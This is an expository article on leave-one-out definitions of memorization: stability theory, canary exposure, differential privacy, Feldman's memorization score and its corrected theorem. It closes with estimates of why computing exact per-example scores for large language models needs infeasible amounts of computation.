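# Leave-one-out definitions of memorization and why they cost too much for large language models

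## Language-model training and the study of memorization before 2019

In machine learning, memorization means that a trained model holds information about a particular training example beyond the patterns that example shares with others. A model that completes "Mary had a little" with "lamb" has probably learned a phrase that appears in thousands of documents, while one that completes a private person's name with the right phone number has probably learned it from a single page. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gave a definition that separates such cases by comparing how well a model does on an example when it is in the training data with how well it does when only that example is missing. This comparison requires training the model again, which takes far too much computation for a large language model, so researchers have worked with substitutes ever since.

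### From text to a trained model

A language model is a neural network, that is, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters), which assigns probabilities to the ways a text might continue. A program first splits the text into tokens: whole words, pieces of words or single characters, depending on the model. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

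Pr(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) · Pr(x₂ | x₁) · … · Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar reads "given".

Training raises the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens that come next in the training data. It does this by lowering the loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss on the batch would change with each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and moves to the next batch. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Per-token accuracy, a cruder measure than the loss, is the share of positions at which the model's most probable token is the one in the text.

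In an image dataset, one training example is one picture with its label. Text has no such obvious unit, because it comes in documents but the network trains on sequences of a fixed length. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes the simplest way to make these sequences, which is to join all the documents into one stream, with an end-of-text token after each, and cut the stream every 1,024 tokens regardless of where documents begin and end. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that packs documents more carefully into sequences of 8,192 tokens, so that fewer are split. With either method, a sequence can hold several short documents or, as *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) points out, a slice from the middle of a long one. So "removing one example" can mean removing a document or a sequence, and these are different experiments.

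To generate text, a program gives the model a prompt, picks the next token using the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines as always taking the most probable token. The same prompt then always yields the same continuation. Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so continuations vary, and even an improbable one will appear given enough samples.

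Training also involves chance. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) describes a training procedure that starts from random weights and uses a random batch of examples at each step. The loss of a large network has no single minimum that every run reaches, so changing the initial weights or the order of the data usually produces different final weights. Two models trained on the same data with the same settings can therefore give different predictions for the same text. It helps to distinguish the training algorithm (the whole procedure, including its random choices) from a training run (one execution, which produces one model). If one model trained with a text completes it and one model trained without it does not, the difference may be due to the text or to chance.

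### Why anyone measures memorization

Privacy is the usual reason for studying memorization. Training data contains messages, addresses and account numbers, often by accident, and a model that has memorized them can reveal them. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, add copyright as a reason, since a model can repeat protected text word for word. They also note that memorization can be useful, for instance when a user wants a fact recalled correctly. Memorization also matters to people who test models, because if test questions have leaked into the training data, a high score may reflect recall of the answers rather than ability. Each of these cases concerns a particular text, such as a phone number, a chapter or an exam question.

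### Leave-one-out stability

The idea of removing one example to see what changes is much older than language models. Statisticians used it to estimate how often a classification rule would err on new cases when they had only the cases used to build it. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, began with the problem of testing a rule on its own training points. For example, a rule might give each point the most common label among the training points within some distance r of it. If r is smaller than the distance between any two training points, each training point's only neighbour is itself. The rule then only memorizes the training labels, so its measured error is zero however badly it does on new points.

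Their remedy was the deleted estimate, now better known as the leave-one-out estimate: classify each training point with a rule built from the other n − 1 points, and count the errors. For any rule that ignores the order of its training points they proved that

E[(deleted estimate − true error)²] ≤ 1/(2n) + 3 · Pr[decision from n points ≠ decision from n − 1 points]

where E stands for the average over random datasets. The estimate is reliable, in other words, if one training point more or less seldom changes the decision on a new point.

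Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, set out a family of definitions of this insensitivity, which they called stability. Write A(S) for the model that algorithm A produces from training set S, S∖i for the same set without its i-th example zᵢ, and ℓ for the loss. Hypothesis stability bounds the average change in loss at a fresh point. Pointwise hypothesis stability bounds the change at the removed example itself:

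E |ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ)| ≤ β

Uniform stability, the strictest of these definitions, requires the change in loss from removing one training example to stay below β for every training set, every removed example and every test point. The purpose was to bound the gap between an algorithm's error on its training data and its error on new data. The argument bears directly on memorization because it shows that, on average, this gap equals the drop in loss at a point when that point replaces one of the training examples. The gap is therefore the average amount by which training on an example lowers the loss on that same example.

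The pointwise version averages over all the training sets that might have been drawn. Although it closely resembles a measure of memorization, β therefore describes an algorithm and a source of data, not individual examples in an actual dataset. Bousquet and Elisseeff also considered only deterministic algorithms, which excludes neural networks as people normally train them. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the theory to randomized algorithms.

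### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how much a modern network could memorize. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard image networks without adjusting any settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Training took only a little longer than with true labels. The networks also fitted images of pure noise.

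When labels are random, a network can't infer one example's label from the others. Beyond the roughly 10% it would get right by guessing, every correct answer on the CIFAR10 training set must therefore come from memorization. With the true labels, the same Inception network under the same settings also reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and 85.75% on the test images. Training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network memorized a label or could have inferred it. The test accuracy suggests that most labels could be inferred, but it doesn't identify which ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, while test error rose steadily with the share of random ones. Evidently, a network can learn the general pattern and memorize the exceptions in a single training run.

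The experiment also counted against uniform stability as an explanation of why networks work on new data. Uniform stability depends only on the algorithm, not on the labels, so the same β must apply to both the run that generalizes and the run that does not. The puzzle is still open, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses it at length.

### Planted secrets and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, extended the study of memorization to text. They took 5 megabytes of financial news, added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120", and trained a character-level language model on it. The model had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole dataset. They stopped training when the loss on held-out text was lowest, before any overtraining. When given the opening words and the first two to four digits, the model completed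 the number.

A low loss on a text does not by itself prove memorization, because fluent English has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared a planted secret with others that they might just as well have planted. They fixed a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, filled it at random, inserted the result (a "canary") into the training data and trained the model. Then they ranked the canary by probability among all the billion ways of filling the format:

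exposure = log₂(number of possible fillings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A canary in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, and one at the top has log₂(10⁹), or about 30. Each extra point halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model would need. In the paper's example, the canary, 281265017, ranked first. The runner-up differed from it by one digit and was about one-fifteenth as probable. Scoring a billion candidates is slow, so researchers usually score a sample and fit a curve to the results, which is why some published exposures exceed the theoretical maximum.

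A canary's exposure tracks the risk that it can be extracted. With about 2³⁰ possible fillings, a search algorithm always recovered the canary from models in which its exposure was above 33, and never from models in which it was below 31. Carlini and colleagues also tested ten credit card and social security numbers that were already in the emails of employees of the energy company Enron. The numbers' exposures ranged from 10 to 52, and the search extracted three of them. Exposure depended heavily on the size of the training set and how often the canary was repeated. In Google's Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish a sentence in an email, a canary inserted 10,000 times among a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10. Overtraining did not cause the memorization, since on a small sample of the news text, exposure rose while the model was still improving on held-out text and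 peaked when that improvement stopped.

Exposure needs no retraining because it compares a text with its possible alternatives in a single model, whereas a leave-one-out test compares two models on the same text. Exposure therefore works only when the alternatives can be listed. This is true of a random number and roughly true of a credit card number, but nobody can list all the passages that could equally well have replaced an ordinary newspaper paragraph. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the fact that exposure suits only carefully crafted training examples as one reason for not using it. It is still used for such examples, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same formula to secret codes planted in the data for a model's later training.

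### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a preventive approach that limits how much one person's presence in the data can change the result. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain the idea with a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. A smoker in the study may then face a higher insurance premium, but the premium would have risen just as much if the smoker had not taken part, so the study has leaked nothing about that smoker.

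Let M be a training algorithm, D and D′ two datasets that differ in a single example, and O any set of models that M might produce. Abadi and colleagues use the standard definition, by which M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The probabilities are over the random choices in training. For example, let O be the set of models that complete a certain sentence correctly, and suppose training without that sentence produces such a model 1% of the time. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding the sentence can raise this to at most about 2.7%, because e is about 2.7. With ε = 0, adding it could not raise the rate at all. The term δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails. It should be smaller than one divided by the number of examples, since otherwise an algorithm could publish one random training example and still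 comply.

Abadi and colleagues achieved this for neural networks by changing each training step. Their algorithm computes how each example in the batch would shift the weights, shortens any shift that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum, so that no single example can move the weights far. When Carlini and colleagues tried the method on their canaries, exposure fell from 31 to at most 3.6, whereas common techniques against overfitting had made no difference. Training became 10 to 100 times slower, and test loss rose from 1.17 to at least 1.26.

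One of their private models had an ε of a billion, which is too large for the inequality to give any meaningful guarantee, yet its exposure was only 2.8. So ε is an upper bound on memorization, sometimes an extremely loose one, rather than a measurement of it. The bound covers the worst case over all datasets and examples, so an algorithm without a useful ε may or may not memorize a given sentence. It also limits only the effect of removing a single example, which helps little when a secret occurs in a hundred documents. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) describes a stricter variant in which D and D′ can differ in everything that one user contributed, but this also helps little with strings that many people have copied.

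Researchers still had no definition for deciding whether an algorithm had memorized an ordinary training example, such as a paragraph of news or an oddly labelled photograph. Feldman knew of no formal definition earlier than his own, which he related to the notions of stability used by Devroye and Wagner and by Bousquet and Elisseeff.

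## Feldman's leave-one-out definition of 2019

Feldman's definition takes the leave-one-out comparison, which theorists of stability had averaged over many possible datasets, and applies it to one example in one actual dataset. It concerns classification, in which each example pairs an input x with a label y, such as a photograph with the word "cat". The memorization score of example i is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h ∼ A(S)] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h ∼ A(S∖i)]

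As in the stability definitions, A is the training algorithm and S is the dataset, here a list of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). S∖i is S without its i-th pair. A now includes random choices, so A(S) is a distribution over models. The notation h ∼ A(S) means that h is the model from one training run on S, and h(xᵢ) is the label that h gives xᵢ. Each probability is therefore the fraction of training runs in which the model gives xᵢ the label yᵢ. To measure a score directly, one would train many models on S and many on S∖i, compute this fraction for each group, and subtract the second from the first.

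The score lies between −1 and 1. A negative score means that training on an example makes the model less likely to get it right, which Feldman does not expect of most practical algorithms.

### Three invented pictures

Suppose a dataset of animal photographs includes an ordinary cat on a sofa, a hairless cat seen from above, and a dog mislabelled "cat".

| Picture (all labelled "cat") | Success rate when trained with it | Success rate when trained without it | Score |
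|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Hairless cat from above | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

Models classify the ordinary cat correctly almost every time, and nearly as often when it is left out of training, because the other cat pictures are enough. Training on the hairless cat raises the success rate from 20 runs in a hundred to 95. For the dog, "success" means agreeing with the mistaken label. Models trained without that picture almost never call it a cat, so nearly all the agreement must come from training on it. The score measures how much a prediction depends on an example, whether or not that dependence is useful, so the dog scores highest of the three even though its label is the one a user would least want the model to learn.

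A low score can have different causes. If models got a blurred picture right in 10% of runs when trained with it and 8% when trained without it, its score would be 0.02. This is close to the ordinary cat's score, although models nearly always get the ordinary cat right and the blurred picture wrong. A second copy of the hairless cat in the dataset would also bring its score close to zero, because models would still train on one copy after the other was removed.

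### The average score and the generalization gap

Suppose the n examples come independently from a distribution P. The score, averaged over all i and over random datasets, then equals the generalization gap (test error minus training error), much as the average drop in loss did in Bousquet and Elisseeff's theory.

The left-hand probability in the definition then averages to the expected accuracy on the training examples, which is 1 minus the training error. In the right-hand probability, the model has never seen example i, so that example is as good as a fresh draw from P. This term averages to 1 minus the test error of models trained on n − 1 examples. Subtracting gives

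expected average score = E[test error after training on n − 1 examples] − E[training error after training on n examples]

Only the missing example separates this from the ordinary gap, and Feldman puts the difference at typically less than 1/n. (His lemma prints the two errors in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.)

The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 fitted every training label, so its average score was roughly its test error, about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. Because no score exceeds 1, an average of 0.90 means that at least 80% of the labels score above 0.5. An average of 0.14 could come from a seventh of the labels scoring 1 and the rest 0, or from every label scoring 0.14. The gap between training and test error therefore measures the total amount of label memorization, but the individual scores are needed to identify which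 labels are memorized.

### An upper limit from differential privacy

Differential privacy also puts a limit on the score. Write p for the success rate with example i in the data and q for the rate without it. In the differential-privacy inequality, let D be S, let D′ be S∖i, and let O be the set of models that give xᵢ the label yᵢ. Then p ≤ e^ε · q + δ, and subtracting q from both sides gives

mem(A, S, i) = p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1) · q + δ ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ

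With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no example can score above about 0.105. The expression on the far right, Feldman's stated limit, exceeds 1 once ε is greater than ln 2 (about 0.69), and then it no longer rules out any score.

The middle expression is still informative when q is small, as it is for the examples that matter most here. For example, if an unusual picture is equally likely to have any of ten labels, judging from the rest of the data, then q = 0.1. With ε = 1, a private algorithm gets that label right in at most 27% of runs, so the score is at most 0.17.

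The inequality also holds with the two datasets exchanged. Applied to the models that get xᵢ wrong, it gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p) + δ. Adding this to the inequality for p and rearranging yields

mem(A, S, i) ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

With a negligible δ, this limit stays below 1 however large ε is. It is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.5 at ε = ln 3 (about 1.1). Low scores do not imply privacy, because each score concerns one prediction on one input, whereas differential privacy covers everything anyone could compute from the model.

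### Why an accurate model might have to memorize

Feldman wanted the definition to help explain why the most accurate models fitted nearly all their training data, when textbook theory recommended penalizing complexity so that a model would ignore outliers and labelling mistakes. In 2019, deep networks typically reached 95–100% accuracy on their training data and often only 50–80% on test data, so by the identity above they were memorizing a large share of their labels.

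His explanation starts from the fact that a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, which differ in species, angle, distance and background. The distribution is long-tailed, meaning that a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large part of the data. In any dataset drawn from it, some subpopulations will have exactly one example, which Feldman calls a singleton, and others will have none.

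If the rest of the data gives no good clue to a singleton's label, an algorithm can fit the singleton only by memorizing it. Whether memorizing helps depends on how frequent the subpopulation is. If its frequency is around 1/n, a model that has memorized the label can get the whole subpopulation right, which lowers the test error by about 1/n. If the frequency is far below 1/n, the label is practically useless. But subpopulations of both kinds can appear exactly once in a dataset of n examples, and the algorithm cannot tell from one example which kind it came from.

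Suppose, adapting a distribution in Feldman's paper, that half of all photographs come from 5,000 uncommon kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half from 50 million freak kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. In a dataset of 10,000 photographs, about 1,840 uncommon kinds and about 5,000 freak kinds will appear exactly once. The labels of the 1,840 are useful for 18% of all future photographs, and the labels of the 5,000 for 0.005%. An algorithm that knew the true frequencies could skip the freak kinds and lose almost no accuracy. Without the frequencies, it can't tell which of the roughly 6,840 singletons are uncommon and which are freak, and if it memorizes none of them, it loses labels that would have helped with 18% of future photographs.

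The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels, because fitting a singleton's label is the best choice whenever that label is more likely to be right than any other, even though a few such labels will be wrong. It does not apply to the mislabelled dog, since the success rate of 0.02 without training on that picture means that a model can already learn the correct label from other pictures. Feldman notes that memorizing is unnecessary in such cases and can even do harm.

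Feldman's argument also assumes that labeling a training photograph correctly helps a model label other members of its subpopulation, which he calls coupling. The argument needs this assumption because exact copies of a training photograph seldom turn up later. Without coupling, one could alter any model to give wrong labels on exactly its training photographs and leave its test error practically unchanged. Feldman proves coupling for certain linear classifiers on high-dimensional data and notes that it also holds naturally for rules that copy the label of the nearest training example. For deep networks, he offers only reasons to expect it.

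### The excess-error theorem

Feldman turned the argument into a theorem about a simplified world with N distinct inputs, each standing for one subpopulation. Every input receives a frequency at random from a fixed list, and a rescaling makes the frequencies add up to 1. The labels come from a distribution that the algorithm may know, and for the moment they contain no errors. For singletons the theorem reads

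expected error of A ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[number of singletons that A's model gets wrong]

where opt is the lowest expected error that any algorithm could achieve with n examples. The factor τ₁ is the price of one mistake:

τ₁ = E[α² · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

with α the frequency of an input. An input of frequency α appears exactly once among n samples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighting every possible α by this probability and taking the average gives τ₁ (the n cancels). It is therefore the expected frequency of an input, given that it appeared once. In the example with the freak kinds it comes to about 0.27/n, since about 27% of the singletons have a frequency of 1/n and the others almost none.

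Feldman's main numerical example is the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common input has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow it. With N = n = 50,000, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the samples are singletons, meaning they appear once. An algorithm that guesses the singletons' labels among ten equally common classes gets 90% of them wrong. Since 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07, its error is about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%. With two classes, it gets half of them wrong, and its error is 4 points above an optimum of 8.5%. This excess error comes from inputs with frequencies near 1/n. If the distribution has none, τ₁ is negligible even when the dataset is full of singletons.

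Limiting memorization also increases error more for smaller groups. For ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies, Feldman calculated that capping every memorization score at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error with 50,000 examples and about 3.5 with 10,000. If a dataset combines groups of people with these numbers of examples and equally varied data, the cap adds more than twice as much error for the smaller group.

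### An error in the theorem

*Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (Assylbekov and Takhanov, October 2026) showed that the theorem is false as stated. The factor τ₁ accounts only for the fact that one input appeared once. But a learning algorithm has the whole dataset, and because the frequencies must add up to 1, the counts of the other inputs also carry information about this input's frequency. Feldman's proof treated the other frequencies as independent of this one, apart from the rescaling.

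Their counterexample has three inputs, three samples and the list (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Here τ₁ is about 0.3317. If one input appears once, another twice and the third not at all, the expected frequency of the singleton is about 0.3302. An algorithm that gets a singleton wrong only in datasets of this shape, and otherwise does as well as possible, incurs slightly less loss per mistake than the theorem's minimum. The discrepancy can be far larger. Assylbekov and Takhanov constructed a series of lists, one for each even n from 4 up, in which the loss claimed by the theorem is about 1,235 times the true loss at n = 32, and this factor grows exponentially with n. The datasets that cause the discrepancy become rarer along the series, and both the true and claimed losses shrink towards zero.

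The repair is to replace τ₁ by the expected frequency of the input given the entire dataset:

excess error on dataset S ≥ sum over observed inputs x of (expected frequency of x given S) × Pr[model gets x wrong]

Every term on the right is positive when the model might get x wrong. So in the noise-free world, the best possible algorithm fits every example it has seen, as Feldman argued. The size of the loss is less certain. Assylbekov and Takhanov leave open whether his conclusions for Zipf and other fixed long-tailed distributions hold for all algorithms, and point out that his results on noisy labels and on the accuracy lost to privacy use the faulty step.

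The 7% figure still holds for the algorithm described above, which guesses on every singleton in every dataset. Assylbekov and Takhanov prove that τ₁ is the expected combined frequency of all singletons divided by their expected number, so it gives the right average when an algorithm treats all singletons alike. To add less than τ₁ to its error per mistake, an algorithm would have to concentrate its mistakes in datasets where singletons contribute less to the error. The definition of the score, its link to the generalization gap and the limit from differential privacy do not involve τ₁.

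### Objections to the definition

The score describes a training algorithm and a dataset, so nobody can compute it from a finished model alone. That is awkward for anyone worried about a model that a company has already released. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead require a definition to depend only on the final model and the example, because with language models people often have nothing else. But a single model that gets the hairless cat right doesn't show whether it would have done so without that picture, so they use a second, "reference" model for comparison. Feldman's score averages over runs, which separates the effect of the example from the luck of one run, but the average may not describe a particular model. One run in twenty gets the hairless cat wrong even after training on it, and a score of 0.75 is misleading for the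 model from that run.

A more serious limitation is that the score only measures memorization of labels. A model can memorize that a strange photograph is labeled "cat" without storing enough information to reproduce the photograph, which usually matters more for privacy. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) extended the long-tail argument to the content of the inputs. In one of its tasks, each input is a string of d bits. Each class fixes the values of a few positions, and the remaining bits are random. With only one example of a class, an algorithm cannot tell the fixed positions from the random ones, so it must keep information about nearly all the bits to recognize the next example.

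Brown and colleagues measured memorization by how much the model would reveal about the training data to an observer who already knew the true distribution. This measure counts only information specific to the sample. They proved that for such tasks any algorithm with nearly optimal accuracy must encode a constant fraction of the nd bits in the data, most of them irrelevant to the task. The theorem does not show that an attacker could extract those bits in a reasonable time, though simple attacks worked very well on small models they trained on synthetic data.

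The distinction between label and content is less sharp for language models. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) observe in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that a language model is also a classifier, whose label is the next token. Every token of a training text after the first is a label, so a model that has memorized all of these labels in order has memorized the text. In general, though, Feldman and colleagues distinguish memorizing a label from memorizing the data point, since a model can memorize the label alone.

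*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes the score on different grounds, arguing that it directly measures generalization. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it compares the scores with how accurately a network can predict random labels for the same pictures, and finds no correlation. This can happen because a network might store a good deal of detail about a picture, such as the ordinary cat, that still scores 0.01 because the network would have classified it correctly without training on it. The score is meant to leave out such storage, since it counts only what the example adds. Finding out everything a network has stored, whether needed or not, therefore requires a different measure.

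Feldman calls a label memorized when its score is above some fixed constant "such as 0.5", but gives no reason for preferring that number. With a cut-off of 0.5, the hairless cat and the dog both count as memorized, and with 0.8 only the dog does. Other researchers have still adopted 0.5. *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), for example, adapts the score to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, uses 0.5 as a predefined threshold, and cites Feldman for it. The mathematics does not need a cut-off, because the identity for the generalization gap and the limits from differential privacy apply to the score itself. Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the whole distribution of scores.

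That adaptation also compares the probability that each model assigns to the true label, whereas Feldman counts only whether the answer is right. If training on an example raises the probability of its true label from 0.51 to 0.99 in every run, Feldman's score is zero, because the model answers correctly either way. Feldman noted that other measures of the difference might suit other applications.

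### Later work on whether memorization is necessary

Several theorists have found versions of the necessity claim in settings with no subpopulations. In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) studied linear regression with more parameters than examples and with random noise of variance σ² in the quantity to predict. They proved that when σ² is small, optimal prediction requires a training error on the order of σ⁴, well below the error of about σ² that would remain if the model fit everything except the noise. With twice as many parameters as examples and σ² = 0.01, the threshold is roughly 0.0002, a fiftieth of the noise variance. Memorization here means only a low training error, so the result supports Feldman's conclusion about fitting but does not use his score.

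*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare features can help a model with new combinations of them, so a rare example may be useful beyond its own subpopulation. The original theory left out this possible benefit.

A model must memorize much more when data is scarce than when it is plentiful. Feldman and colleagues considered the problem of recognizing members of a cluster from n examples of it, each described by d numbers. If the clusters are Gaussian (bell-shaped), any reasonably accurate algorithm must retain on the order of d/n bits about its training examples beyond what it learns about the cluster, so ten times as many examples reduce the minimum about tenfold. For the bit-string task of Brown and colleagues, the minimum falls much faster, by a factor of about four with each additional example. *Privacy for Free in the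 Overparameterized Regime* (2024) is consistent with this pattern. It describes a family of simple models in which strong differential privacy barely reduces accuracy, and attributes this to a surplus of samples.

Results on stochastic convex optimization, which means minimizing a bowl-shaped loss using random samples, seem at first to conflict. In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) used a measure of roughly how well someone with the model could identify its training examples. They proved that in one standard setting this measure must grow at least as fast as 1/ε², where ε is now the excess error, so halving the error quadruples the minimum. They also designed an adversary that identifies a significant fraction of the training samples in particular problems. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection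 and Quantization* (2025) replies that for every algorithm that memorizes in this setting, there is another with comparable generalization error that does not. The second algorithm projects the model onto random directions and rounds the result. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) warns, based on such results, against reading the necessity of memorization too broadly. None of this work uses the leave-one-out score, so it limits the general claim more than it limits Feldman's argument about labels.

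A weaker point in his argument is the assumption that a singleton's label is hard to predict from the rest of the data. Cheng and colleagues describe it as the assumption that the labels of different subpopulations are essentially independent. But real subpopulations often resemble one another. A model trained on a hundred species of bird may well recognize a new species as a bird without having trained on it. The picture of that species then has a low memorization score, and the model can fit it without memorizing anything. Brown and colleagues make a similar assumption, call it a significant simplification for language and images, and expect weaker results to hold without it. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. To find out for a particular dataset, one would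 have to measure how well models predict its rare examples when trained without them.

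## Why exact leave-one-out scores are out of reach for large language models

To test Feldman's argument on a real dataset, researchers need scores for individual examples. They can estimate the average score from one training run and some held-out examples, because it equals the generalization gap. Individual scores take much more compute because each requires models trained without that example, so a dataset of n examples requires n separate groups of models.

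### The number of training runs

Let q again be the probability that a model trained without example i gets it right. To estimate q, train t models on S∖i, each with its own random choices, and take the fraction that succeed. The variance of this fraction is q(1 − q)/t, and since q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5,

variance ≤ 0.25/t

Estimating a score with a standard deviation of σ therefore takes about 0.25/σ² runs for one example and 0.25 · n/σ² for all n examples. With σ = 0.1, this is 25 runs per example, or 1.25 million runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) give the same order of growth, n/σ², and say that a σ below 0.1 would take millions of runs on a dataset of that size.

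Estimating the success rate with the example included adds little computation, because the same full-dataset models can be used for every example. Training 2,500 of them would reduce the standard deviation of that estimate to 0.01 and lengthen the whole job by only 0.2%.

A σ of 0.1 is fairly crude. The estimate will usually fall within 0.2 of the true value, which is close enough to tell the hairless cat (0.75) from the ordinary one (0.01). But an example with a true score of 0.45 could easily come out above 0.5, Feldman's suggested cut-off. The number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of σ, so reducing σ to 0.01 would take 2,500 runs per example, or 125 million in all.

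The figure of 0.25 is a worst case. For the mislabelled dog, q is 0.02 and q(1 − q) is about 0.02, so two runs would bring σ down to 0.1. But an experimenter who doesn't know q can't tell that two runs are enough, because two runs would also both fail more than half the time if q were 0.2. The experimenter could save many runs by starting with a few per example and adding more where the results disagree, but each example needs a separate dataset, so the total number of runs can never fall below n.

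Exact leave-one-out is infeasible even on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits long used as an easy test. Feldman and Zhang mention an earlier group that searched MNIST for single training examples with a noticeable effect on single test examples and found none. Feldman and Zhang did find such pairs by training on random subsets, which leave out many examples at once. They concluded that finding the pairs by direct leave-one-out would take too many runs to reach statistical significance.

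### The price of the runs

For a language model, one must first decide what counts as getting an example right. If it means reproducing the rest of a document from its opening, each run is a success or a failure and the calculation above applies unchanged. The variance limit of 0.25/t also holds for per-token accuracy, because it lies between 0 and 1, though the true variance is usually much smaller. The limit does not hold for the loss, which has no upper bound.

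A realistic model for the calculation comes from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, who trained a network with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and then retrained it without some of that text. To process one token, a network multiplies a number by nearly every weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Computing how the loss would change with each weight takes about four more. So one training run costs about

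6 × 1.6 billion × 33.6 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations

One H100, a chip commonly used for training, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, the run would take about nine days on a single chip.

If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the dataset has 33.6 million documents. Training once without each document takes about 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations in total. With 25 runs per document, the total is 2.7 × 10²⁹.

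Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a more recent and higher *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By that figure, GPT-6 Astra took about three million times as much computation to train as the model whose memorization is being measured. A single deletion run per document for that smaller model would still take as much computation as training GPT-6 Astra 11 times, and 25 runs per document as much as training it 270 times.

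According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion to build. At 40% of its peak speed, it could do the equivalent of nearly one of these training runs every second, so 840 million runs would take it about 30 years. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a larger Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 runs the size of GPT-4's each month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common estimate, that site could do the 840 million runs in about five years.

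### How the total grows with the size of the model

Larger models cost more per run, and they usually also train on more documents, so the total rises faster than the price of a run. Write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of tokens and C for the cost of one run. Liu and colleagues describe about 20 tokens per parameter as approximately optimal for a given amount of computation, and their own model is close to that ratio. Then

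C = 6ND = 6 · (D/20) · D = 0.3 · D²

so D is proportional to the square root of C. The number of documents is proportional to D, and the total is the number of documents times the cost of a run:

total ∝ √C · C = C^1.5

If one run takes 100 times as much computation, the complete set of scores takes 1,000 times as much. The exponent depends on how the developer uses the extra computation. The total grows only in proportion to C if the developer enlarges the network and keeps the data fixed, but as C² if the developer adds data and keeps the network fixed.

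The table below uses the same assumptions (1,000 tokens and 25 runs per document) for three model sizes, each with roughly 20 training tokens per parameter.

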